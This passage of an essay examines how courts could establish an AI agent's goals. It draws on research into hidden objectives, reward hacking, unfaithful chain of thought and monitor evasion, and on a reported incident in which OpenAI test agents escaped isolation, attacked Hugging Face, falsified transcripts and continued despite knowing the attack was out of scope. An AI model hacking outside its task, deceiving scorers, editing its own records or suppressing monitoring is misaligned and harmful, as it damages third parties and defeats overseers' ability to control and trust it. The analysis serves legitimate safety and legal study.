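One way to test a method for finding goals is to build a model whose goal is already known. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have a concealed aim and asked other researchers to discover it. The aim was to get high scores from reward models, the automatic graders that score answers during training. The researchers trained the model on documents describing invented quirks of these graders, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the quirks and to avoid admitting what it was doing. The model also exploited quirks described only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim rather than a list of tricks.

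Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the aim. Three could inspect its internal numbers and training data, and all three found the aim, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to make the model reveal it. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, as an ordinary customer can, and did not find the aim.

The result shows that a language model can have a definite aim that it conceals and that investigators can find. This supports the second possibility in the opening section, that there is a true answer nobody has yet read. The comparison between the teams is weaker evidence that access mattered. Even if access made no difference, there was a one-in-four chance that the one team to fail would be the team with the least access. The three successful teams also had both the model's internal numbers and its training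 data, so the result can't show how much they needed the internal numbers once they had the training data.

The planted aim was probably also easier to find than a natural one, because the training data contained documents about it. The coin game's training levels contain no description of a goal of running to the right. If the storage agent learned to satisfy a completion check, it most likely did so by trial and error over thousands of tasks, none of which describes that goal in words. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a further test from January 2026, "Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur". It used models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly, and a saboteur that hid its aim would be a harder test.

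In most civil claims, a claimant has to show that something is more likely than not. A prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which has no official percentage but is far more demanding. Suppose investigators start by thinking it equally likely that the storage agent wanted free space, wanted to pass the check, or was following the literal words. They have an internal test for the second goal. On models with planted goals, the test gave a positive result for 90% of those that had this goal and 20% of those that didn't. If the test is positive for the storage agent, the chance that it wanted to pass the check is

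(1/3 × 0.9) / (1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.2) ≈ 69%

This would be enough in a civil claim but far from enough in a criminal trial. A second positive result from an independent, equally accurate test would raise the figure to 91%. But two tests that read the same network may well make the same mistakes, in which case the second adds little. The error rates come from tests on planted goals, and the defendant's expert would ask whether they hold for goals that a model picked up by accident.

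### Preferences that hold and preferences that move

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which found coherent values in language models, examines whether models merely repeat opinions or have values that shape their decisions. It tests whether a model's choices fit a utility function, which gives every outcome a number on a single scale. No utility function fits a model that, for example, prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Gambles provide a stricter test. If a model's choices imply that A is worth 10, B is worth 4 and C is worth nothing, then an even chance of A or C is worth 5, and the model should prefer that gamble to getting B for certain.

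*Utility Engineering* reports that the choices of more capable models fit a single scale of preference better. This is evidence against models answering at random, and it suggests that there is something definite to find. It doesn't show where in the network the preferences are, or that they govern what the model does when given a task such as clearing a disk. A model that had only learned to give approved answers would also look consistent.

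On the other side, *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined surveys meant to measure which culture's values a language model shares. It tested three assumptions behind such surveys, and none held up well. The models' apparent preferences changed with the format of the questions, so the results reflected the survey's design and not just the model. Agreement with a culture on some issues was a poor guide to agreement on others. Prompts meant to make a model represent a chosen culture steered it erratically.

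The format of a question can create a preference. For example, if a model has to choose between saving a life in one country and saving a life in another, its answers will produce a ranking of countries, even though it might have said the lives were equally valuable if that had been an option.

Khan and colleagues' result fits the third possibility in the opening section, in which what a model wants depends on the prompt and the task. But the studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Trhlik and colleagues found that changing the task preserved the broad order of a model's preferences but altered the rates at which it traded one outcome against another. So a developer might establish that its agent prefers keeping a client's records to destroying them, but not how much free space would lead the agent to destroy them. Chalmers compares such cases to what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel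 calls "in-between believing". A person whose answer depends on how someone asks may have no settled belief, only something like a belief in each context.

Neither kind of study would prove much about the invoices on its own. A survey of the agent's preferences describes what it chooses when asked, and the other side's lawyer could get a different answer by asking in a different format. To meet even the civil standard of proof, an expert would need to show that the preference held under the conditions recorded in the firm's log.

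### Steady errors and scattered ones

The storage agent may also have had no purpose in deleting the invoices. Hägele and colleagues measure how consistently a model repeats its mistakes by dividing its error into bias² and variance. Suppose two agents each run four times on identical copies of a disk, and neither should delete any of the client's files.

| | Client files deleted in each run | Average | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Variance's share |
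|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| Erratic agent | 0, 0, 0, 20 | 5 | 25 | 75 | 100 | 75% |

Total error is the average of the squared mistakes, which is 100 for the steady agent and 400 ÷ 4 = 100 for the erratic one. Bias² is the squared distance between the agent's average result and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance between each run and the agent's own average, which for the erratic agent is (25 + 25 + 25 + 225) ÷ 4 = 75. The two agents have the same total error, but only the steady one behaves as though something in it favours deleting the client's files.

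Models make more erratic errors on longer tasks, and this is only partly because harder questions take longer. When Hägele and colleagues compared runs on the same question, the runs with more reasoning than usual were less consistent, though about as accurate. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time it was asked a question about being disconnected. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Making the networks larger improved their aim for the right point more than it improved how steadily they moved towards it. The researchers expect that future AI failures will sometimes resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

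Their results are less reassuring for a case like the storage agent's. They further divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the developers wanted. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, which had clear right answers, but they worry that it will dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing. One example is an agent trained to satisfy a completion check when its developer wanted useful files left alone.

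The split also depends on which outcome someone measures. For example, an agent might want only to lower the storage figure and not care which folders it deletes. Over four runs, it might free exactly 50 GB each time but delete the invoices only once. Its behavior would look erratic to an investigator who counts invoices but steady to one who measures free space. Harm that occurs in only some runs is therefore weak evidence that an agent has no goal, since the harm may be a side effect of pursuing one consistently.

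A firm can reduce erratic errors without knowing their cause. Averaging several answers divides the variance by the number of answers and leaves the bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues consider this impractical for actions that nobody can undo, but the firm could have the agent list the files it would delete on three separate runs, and delete only those on all three lists. If each run has an independent one-in-four chance of listing the invoices, the chance that all three do is 1 in 64, but the check would not stop the steady agent, which would list them every time.

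Reruns are among the better kinds of evidence for a court because the other side's expert can repeat them. If the agent deletes the invoices in a quarter of several hundred reruns, a court could accept that rate with considerable confidence. The rate would help a client show that the risk was real and measurable. It would be much harder to prove that the agent aimed at the client's loss, since it didn't delete the invoices in three runs out of four.

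### Whether written reasoning gives the real reasons

The firm's log also contains some of the agent's chain of thought, which is the closest thing the firm has to a thought log. The text is already in English and often mentions goals. Chalmers argues that it may misdescribe what happened inside the model and may leave out what mattered most. He cites Turpin and colleagues (2023), who gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons.

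Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added a hint about the answer to a question, selected the cases where the hint changed the model's answer, and checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. They also trained models on tasks where a hidden flaw in the scoring let a wrong answer earn full marks. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in most of these tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. The storage agent may similarly have learned to satisfy a check without ever mentioning it in writing.

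On these figures, the lack of any mention of the check in the log is only weak evidence that the check had no influence. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that the check influenced the storage agent, and that an influenced agent would mention it a quarter of the time. If the agent never mentions the check in the log, the chance falls only to 43%. A line such as "the check only looks at free space, so any large folder will do" would be much stronger evidence, as long as agents seldom invent such remarks. Together with the deletion itself, it could well satisfy the civil standard of proof.

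Written reasoning is more reliable when a model needs it to complete the task. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) distinguishes text that rationalises an answer from text that helps the model reach it. A model that has to write down the steps of a difficult plan has trouble keeping the plan out of its text. But a model can delete a folder with one short command, without writing a plan first.

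Models can also do a growing range of tasks without writing anything down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI itself describes GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought as less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A log from a 2026 agent may therefore reveal less than one from a 2025 agent doing the same job.

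### Ruling out a hidden goal

Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, treats this as a reason to inspect models' internal activity directly. His team used to aim for a full understanding of how networks work. Over the past year it has moved towards research that could help with safety within 18 months, including investigations into what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems. Both teams, which are among the leading groups in the field, are still trying to read models, but a court is unlikely to get a complete account of the storage agent's goals from either of them soon.

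Lindsey also writes that alignment training, which is meant to make a model pursue what its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This further supports the view that a model's goals shift with its situation. It also limits what a developer can prove by describing its training. Evidence that the developer trained the storage agent to respect other people's files would help show that the developer took care, but would be poor evidence that the agent respected them on a disk unlike any in its training.

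Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is the most thorough public attempt to argue that a model has no dangerous hidden goal. It distinguishes misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and concludes that severe, unnoticed misalignment of the first kind is "very unlikely". It gives four arguments for this, each of which supports a weaker conclusion on its own. Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its direct assessment of the current ones each support a rating of "unlikely". Its experiments with deliberately corrupted training and its review of how it trained the current models each support only "somewhat unlikely".

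Weak arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a flaw. If a model could recognise tests and behave well during them, the assessments of both earlier and current models would be misleading for the same reason. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations. It also lists the possibility that misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. Anthropic claims only that the expected harm from such context-dependent misalignment is low.

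METR's researchers were less confident. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but asked for only minor changes and removed nothing.

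METR's judgement is about catastrophes. The main reason for reassurance doesn't apply to the storage agent, because deleting a folder takes very little capability. If Anthropic, with full access to its own models, can't confidently rule out a hidden goal, the storage agent's developer is unlikely to do so for one client's lawsuit. The client would have just as much trouble proving that a particular hidden goal existed. With evidence this thin, whichever side has to prove its claim about what the agent wanted will usually lose.

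## What investigators could establish after a car crash and a hack

Two real inquiries show some of what investigators can find out. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software's internal states were labelled, so investigators could read how it had classified her at each moment. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents had no labelled states, but they had written at great length about what they were doing.

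### The test car's log

The car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles per hour. The software then gave her a label, because it used an object's type to predict where the object would go. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, obtained the data from Uber. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

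| Seconds before impact | Label | Where the software expected the object to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Other (an unknown object) | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, changing several times | Along the next lane, or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
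| 1.5 | Other | Nowhere, but partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, fully in its way |

The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. Each time it changed her label, it discarded its record of where she had been. She was walking across the road, but the software kept treating her as a new, stationary object or as traffic moving along the next lane. According to the NTSB, the design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

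The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms, so they had programmed it to delay braking for one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. It did not warn the operator when the delay began. The engineers had also programmed it not to brake hard if a collision was unavoidable, even to reduce its severity. After the delay, the software sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

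The log shows roughly when it became too late for the car to stop. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but its limits meant it took 1.4 seconds to reach that rate. From 45 miles per hour, the car would travel about 26 metres during the build-up and another 16 metres before it stopped, or 42 metres in all. The car was nearly 50 metres from the point of impact when the software first classified Herzberg as a bicycle, so a correct prediction then could have saved her. When the software predicted a collision, the car was only about 22 metres away.

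Engineers could also repair the fault and check whether the repair worked. Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's history when its label changed. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

Most of the causes the NTSB identified were outside the software. It said the probable cause was that the operator, distracted by her personal phone, failed to watch the road. A camera inside the car recorded her looking down 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log contained no input from her in the last 19 minutes.

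The NTSB also found that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators badly and done too little about "automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. It listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as further factors. Uber had set up the car so that Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. When Volvo simulated the crash with that braking on, the car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Fortune reports that Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash, and that the unit running the tests had no formal safety plan.

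### Blame for the nearest human

Prosecutors charged only the operator. In March 2019 an Arizona county attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Uber settled privately with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash.

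The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, when an automated system fails, the person closest to it absorbs the blame despite having had limited control over what happened, and this protects the system and the company behind it. One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where a light on the control panel led operators to think a valve had closed when it was stuck open. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and handed control to pilots who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude.

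The Tempe operator fits this description only partly. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, so she was partly to blame. But it also described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, and Uber had chosen to rely on one person to do a job that people are known to do badly. The company was careless too, so it is hard to defend prosecuting only her.

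Unreadable systems make this outcome more likely, because a person's conduct may be the only part of what happened that investigators can easily follow. In the invoice case, the employee who typed "free up storage" is in the same position as the operator. The prompt is the clearest statement of purpose in the firm's log, so investigators who looked only for readable evidence would hold that employee responsible.

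### A car with no labels

Suppose the test car had instead used a single neural network that turned camera images directly into steering and braking. In 2016, Nvidia engineers described such a network for steering, trained on recordings of human drivers. After a crash, investigators could recover the video, the network's commands and, if someone had saved them, the millions of numbers it calculated for each image, but none of those numbers would have a label such as "bicycle".

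The investigators would see that the car failed to brake but could not look up why. Several faults could explain the failure, and each needs a different repair. The network might have responded to Herzberg as it would to a shadow. It might have detected a person and treated her as if she would wait. Or it might have copied human drivers who seldom had to brake on that kind of road.

They would have to experiment, for example by editing the video to remove the bicycle, move Herzberg to a crosswalk or turn night into day, and seeing when the network braked. They could also train a probe to detect signs of a pedestrian in the network's internal activity. After many trials, these methods might well show that the network stopped for people only at crosswalks, but investigators got a more exact answer straight away from the Uber log.

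The rest of the NTSB's findings would hardly change, because the evidence about the phone, the lone operator, the disabled Volvo brakes and the missing safety plan came from cameras, phone records, interviews and company documents. The labels helped engineers repair the software much more than they helped anyone decide who was at fault.

### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face attack left a very different record. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices, over three visits in July and August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and its unedited chain of thought. They also had more than 70,000 messages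 and files that the agents had sent one another, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI had given the agents a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. By mistake, an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs are impossible to break into that way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and some 700 of these joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an already public model whose usual filters against hacking OpenAI had switched off for the test.

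To find out why the agents attacked Hugging Face, Wijk and colleagues used AI to tag the reasons 100 of them gave in their chains of thought. All 100 had joined within about an hour on 11 July, when the attack was growing fastest. An agent could receive several tags.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
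| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| A general look around | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the practice program | 25 |
| Help for other agents | 21 |

These tags add up to 367, so the average agent had between three and four reasons. When the tagging model had to choose a main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records of other attempts for about 30. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer rather than steal answers. Hugging Face's own investigation indicated instead that the agents were trying to obtain the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The figures are consistent with both accounts being partly true, and Hugging Face's losses are the same either way.

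### A false belief about the scorer

The agents attacked Hugging Face because of a mistaken belief about how they would be scored. Within hours of making contact, they had found a shortcut that produced the right data for any task, and they could have submitted that data for full marks. But their instructions said they would fail if they used any method except the specified weakness. From this and the published paper on ExploitGym, they concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify them. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI's scorer did not check the transcripts for this.

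An explanation in terms of beliefs and aims fits the attack well. The agents wanted to pass, believed that a strict scorer stood in their way, and went looking for information about it. The scorer that OpenAI actually used can't explain the attack, because it would have rewarded the agents for stopping. Even someone who knew all of its code would not have predicted what they did. The coin game raised the same problem on a smaller scale.

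The agents' behaviour also supports this explanation, which matters because a model's written reasoning can be misleading on its own. One agent directing much of the work sent others to look for a link between Hugging Face's computers and the practice programs. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, as one would expect if the break-in was only a means to something else.

Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing their tests, because the results might help the others. Many also shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks. A desire to pass its own test therefore doesn't fully explain what each agent did. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this behavior. The agents may have been pursuing something like the group's success,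 or they may have been cooperating out of habit, with no further aim.

The best way to test the explanation would be to run the same agents again and tell them how the scorer really worked. If they submitted the shortcut answer and did not attack Hugging Face, that would be strong evidence the false belief caused the attack. Wijk and colleagues could not run this test on the research model, which accounted for nearly all the agents, because they had no way to send it prompts. OpenAI stated that its own researchers had no way to do so either.

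### Agents that knew and agents that held back

The transcripts contain clear evidence that agents recognised the attack as outside their task. Wijk and colleagues checked between 10 and 30 transcripts and found that agents often described what they or others were doing as unintended. They found none that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the test. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's computers. Another accepted that the attack was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

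A person who wrote that sentence would find it hard to claim ignorance. It is much better evidence of knowledge than a file name that merely appeared in an agent's input, because it shows that the agent had processed the fact and given a reason for disregarding it. Whether such a sentence could matter under computer-crime law is a separate question.

A few agents held back from some or all of the attack. One decided that the activity was malicious and took no part. Another had obtained the power to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and chose not to use it, but continued with the rest of the attack. A third had broken into an account that could send email, and considered using it to ask a researcher for access to private data. It asked the other agents for consent. One objected that this would mean manipulating a real person, and the email was never sent.

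These were exceptions, as more than 90% of the 533 agents in contact at the height of the attack joined in. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none did so. One agent reasoned that reporting exposed passwords was not its task.

The agents that held back show that agents of the same kinds, in the same situation, could recognise the harm and act on it, so the impossible tasks did not make the attack inevitable. They also make it harder to say what "the model" wanted, because copies of the same model made different choices after reading different things. A court asking about the research model's intentions might have to settle for evidence of how often its copies joined in.

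OpenAI supplied the transcripts, most of which it had found by searching for agents that had been in contact with other agents. Those agents were a small fraction of the tens of thousands it launched, and they often had an impossible task. The results therefore can't show how often an agent would behave like this in ordinary use.

### Limits of the evidence

The agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, so the record did not always show what the agents had done. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious trials of this, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. But the investigators could not rule out more careful falsification, which would have been harder to notice. A flight recorder is useful partly because the pilot cannot edit it, and the firm with the storage agent should likewise keep its log somewhere the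 agent cannot write to.

The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and cost about $400,000 in computing, as much as the invoice client lost. It made errors that took them some time to catch, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. Some of the attackers had run on the same model. Wijk and colleagues did not notice it lying, but they were not confident they would have.

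This affects the figure of 97 out of 100, which the investigators had no time to check in detail. Scattered mistakes would matter little, since 78 agents would still have wanted information about the scorer even if a fifth of the tags were wrong. A bias across all the tags would be more serious. If the analysing model tended to read curiosity about the scorer into vague remarks, all 97 tags could be overstated in the same way. Human readers could check a random sample of the transcripts in a few weeks, which would settle most of the doubt.

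OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and they acknowledge that this influenced some of their wording, though they stand by their findings.

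The largest gap came from the investigators' agreement with OpenAI, which did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Because a developer's fault depends mostly on those matters, the report leaves largely open what OpenAI should have done differently, though it is the fullest public account of what a group of AI agents was trying to do.

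### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it strictly controlled such tests. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face.

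Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also claims that it created a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. Neither claim requires the state to prove whether the agents wanted information about the scorer or the answers to the test. The complaint does state that the models often act destructively and deceptively to complete their tasks, but it presents this as a known danger that OpenAI should have guarded against.

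The state alleges that OpenAI *knew* its models were dangerous, so it still has to argue about knowledge. But the knowledge in question is the company's, and a court can order a company to hand over its emails.

Some evidence for foreseeability is already public. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents gained unauthorised control of one of OpenAI's internal systems on 26 June. Their heavy use of it caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day and paused some tests. It approved a restart on 7 July, and the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. OpenAI can reply that it had dealt with the weakness it knew about before it restarted, and that the agents then found others. But negligence usually requires only that the kind of harm be foreseeable, not the exact route, and a company that had just seen its agents take over one system had good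 reason to expect them to try another.

The claim about misleading statements rests on comparing what OpenAI knew with what it published. Xinhua reports an allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists several earlier cases from the complaint, involving the Wikimedia Foundation, the RubyGems software library and Australian government websites.

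Public nuisance may be harder to prove. The July attack struck one company, and Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. California has to rely on the other incidents and on what might happen next to show that the public at large was in danger. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports Bonta's argument that OpenAI's conduct could put critical infrastructure at risk.

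California wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two defendants would together owe $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be far larger if the court counted a violation for every person OpenAI misled. The state also wants OpenAI to repay money it obtained improperly, surrender any profits from the alleged violations and change how it works. A court order about how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

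### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. According to Boone, he also said that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. He did not argue that the agents were responsible for their own actions, a defence that section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code was meant to rule out.

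The point about other laboratories is a limited defense for OpenAI, because if every laboratory has identified the problem, OpenAI could foresee it. Common practice is some evidence of reasonable care, but American courts have long been willing to find a whole industry careless. Judge Learned Hand reasoned this way in 1932 about tugboat owners who did not equip their boats with radios. The comparison with other laboratories is stronger as an argument about fairness, since other developers may have run similar tests and been luckier.

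OpenAI's disclosures have also become evidence against it. Bonta's complaint cites an October announcement that agents in use inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and a research report from the following month that more capable models are harder to supervise. Companies may disclose less if what they publish can be used against them. American law deals with this problem for transport accidents by barring NTSB reports from lawsuits for damages. No such rule covers the investigation at OpenAI. A similar rule for AI incidents might encourage companies to cooperate, though claimants would still need access to the underlying logs and documents.

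Access currently depends heavily on what the company chooses to share. OpenAI gave three invited researchers more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September and, according to Stanciuc's description of the complaint, received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. If that is accurate, the state learned less from OpenAI than the researchers did, despite its legal powers.

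### Other states and other suits

Other states acted on the attack before California did. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that by early August, a group of 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's had told OpenAI to preserve everything it had on the intrusion. This was a sensible first step, because deleting the research model or its transcripts would make any later inquiry much harder. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a complaint much like California's, that safeguards and oversight failed.

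Other governments have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT rather than the attack. At least eight US states had done so before California sued, according to Boone. They allege that the chatbot harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and has coached people to hurt themselves or others. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that British Columbia has sued over a mass shooting at a school, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT.

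These cases also focus on what the company knew and did. Florida's June 2026 complaint goes further by naming OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. The Florida Attorney General wants to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful" conduct. To succeed, the state would have to prove something about Altman's state of mind, and it can draw on evidence from messages, meetings and sworn testimony.

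## Legal claims that turn on knowledge or intent

Florida's case against Sam Altman is one of many legal claims that depend on what somebody knew or intended. The table lists the main ones that AI systems have complicated, along with two related claims that don't require knowledge or intent.

| Claim | Mental element | Whose mind counts | What courts have accepted in its place |
|---|---|---|---|
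| Undoing a contract because the other side made a mistake (Singapore) | Knowledge of the mistake | The programmer's, if simple software made the contract | What a reasonable person would have known, together with sharp practice |
| Deceit (England) | Knowing that a statement is false and intending someone to believe it | The person responsible for the statement | Recklessness about whether it is true |
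| Defamation of a public figure (US) | Knowing that the statement is false | The publisher's | Reckless disregard of whether it is true |
| Defamation of a private person (US) | Usually none beyond negligence | Nobody's | Lack of reasonable care |
| Intentional discrimination (US) | Purpose | The decision-maker's | Circumstantial evidence, such as a false explanation |
| Disparate-impact discrimination (US) | None | Nobody's | Unequal results that the employer cannot justify |
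| Computer intrusion (US and UK) | Intending to gain access without permission | The person who gains access or causes it | For some offences, recklessness about damage, but not about access |

The AI system's own state of mind does not count in any of these claims. Deceit, public-figure defamation, intentional discrimination and computer intrusion all fail if no person had the required knowledge or intention, or was reckless where recklessness is enough. The invoice client can rely on negligence or contract instead, but some other victims have no good substitute.

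### What the programmer knew

On 19 April 2017, the trading system at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, bought ether for two customers at about ten bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market price. Neither customer had decided to buy. Quoine had changed some passwords and forgotten to update the program that fetched outside prices, so few orders were left on the exchange. The system then calculated that the customers could no longer cover their loans, and automatically bought the ether at the best price on offer.

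The seller was a trading firm, B2C2. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of ten bitcoin per ether for times when the software had too little market data. B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract.

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because its customers had made a mistake. In Singapore, that argument works only if the other side knew of the mistake, or should have known and behaved unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until the morning after, so the majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal considered what Boonen, who wrote B2C2's trading software, knew between writing the code and the trades. They asked whether he had set the price knowing that only someone making a mistake would ever accept it,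 and intending to profit from that mistake. Quoine lost because the trial judge had found that he mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The majority also thought that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract.

Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning the facts, no matter when the trader learned them. That was easy to answer, because B2C2 itself had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown". He wrote that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", and saw no reason why an obvious malfunction should bind people. The majority found this artificial, since both sides had chosen to trade without a final check of the terms. Mance's test would also leave a firm unsure whether an unusually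 profitable trade was final.

The majority's rule fits a trained network badly. The majority stressed that B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input. Engineers can make many neural networks do the same, so determinism is not quite the right distinction. It mattered more that Boonen had chosen the number ten, so a court could ask him why.

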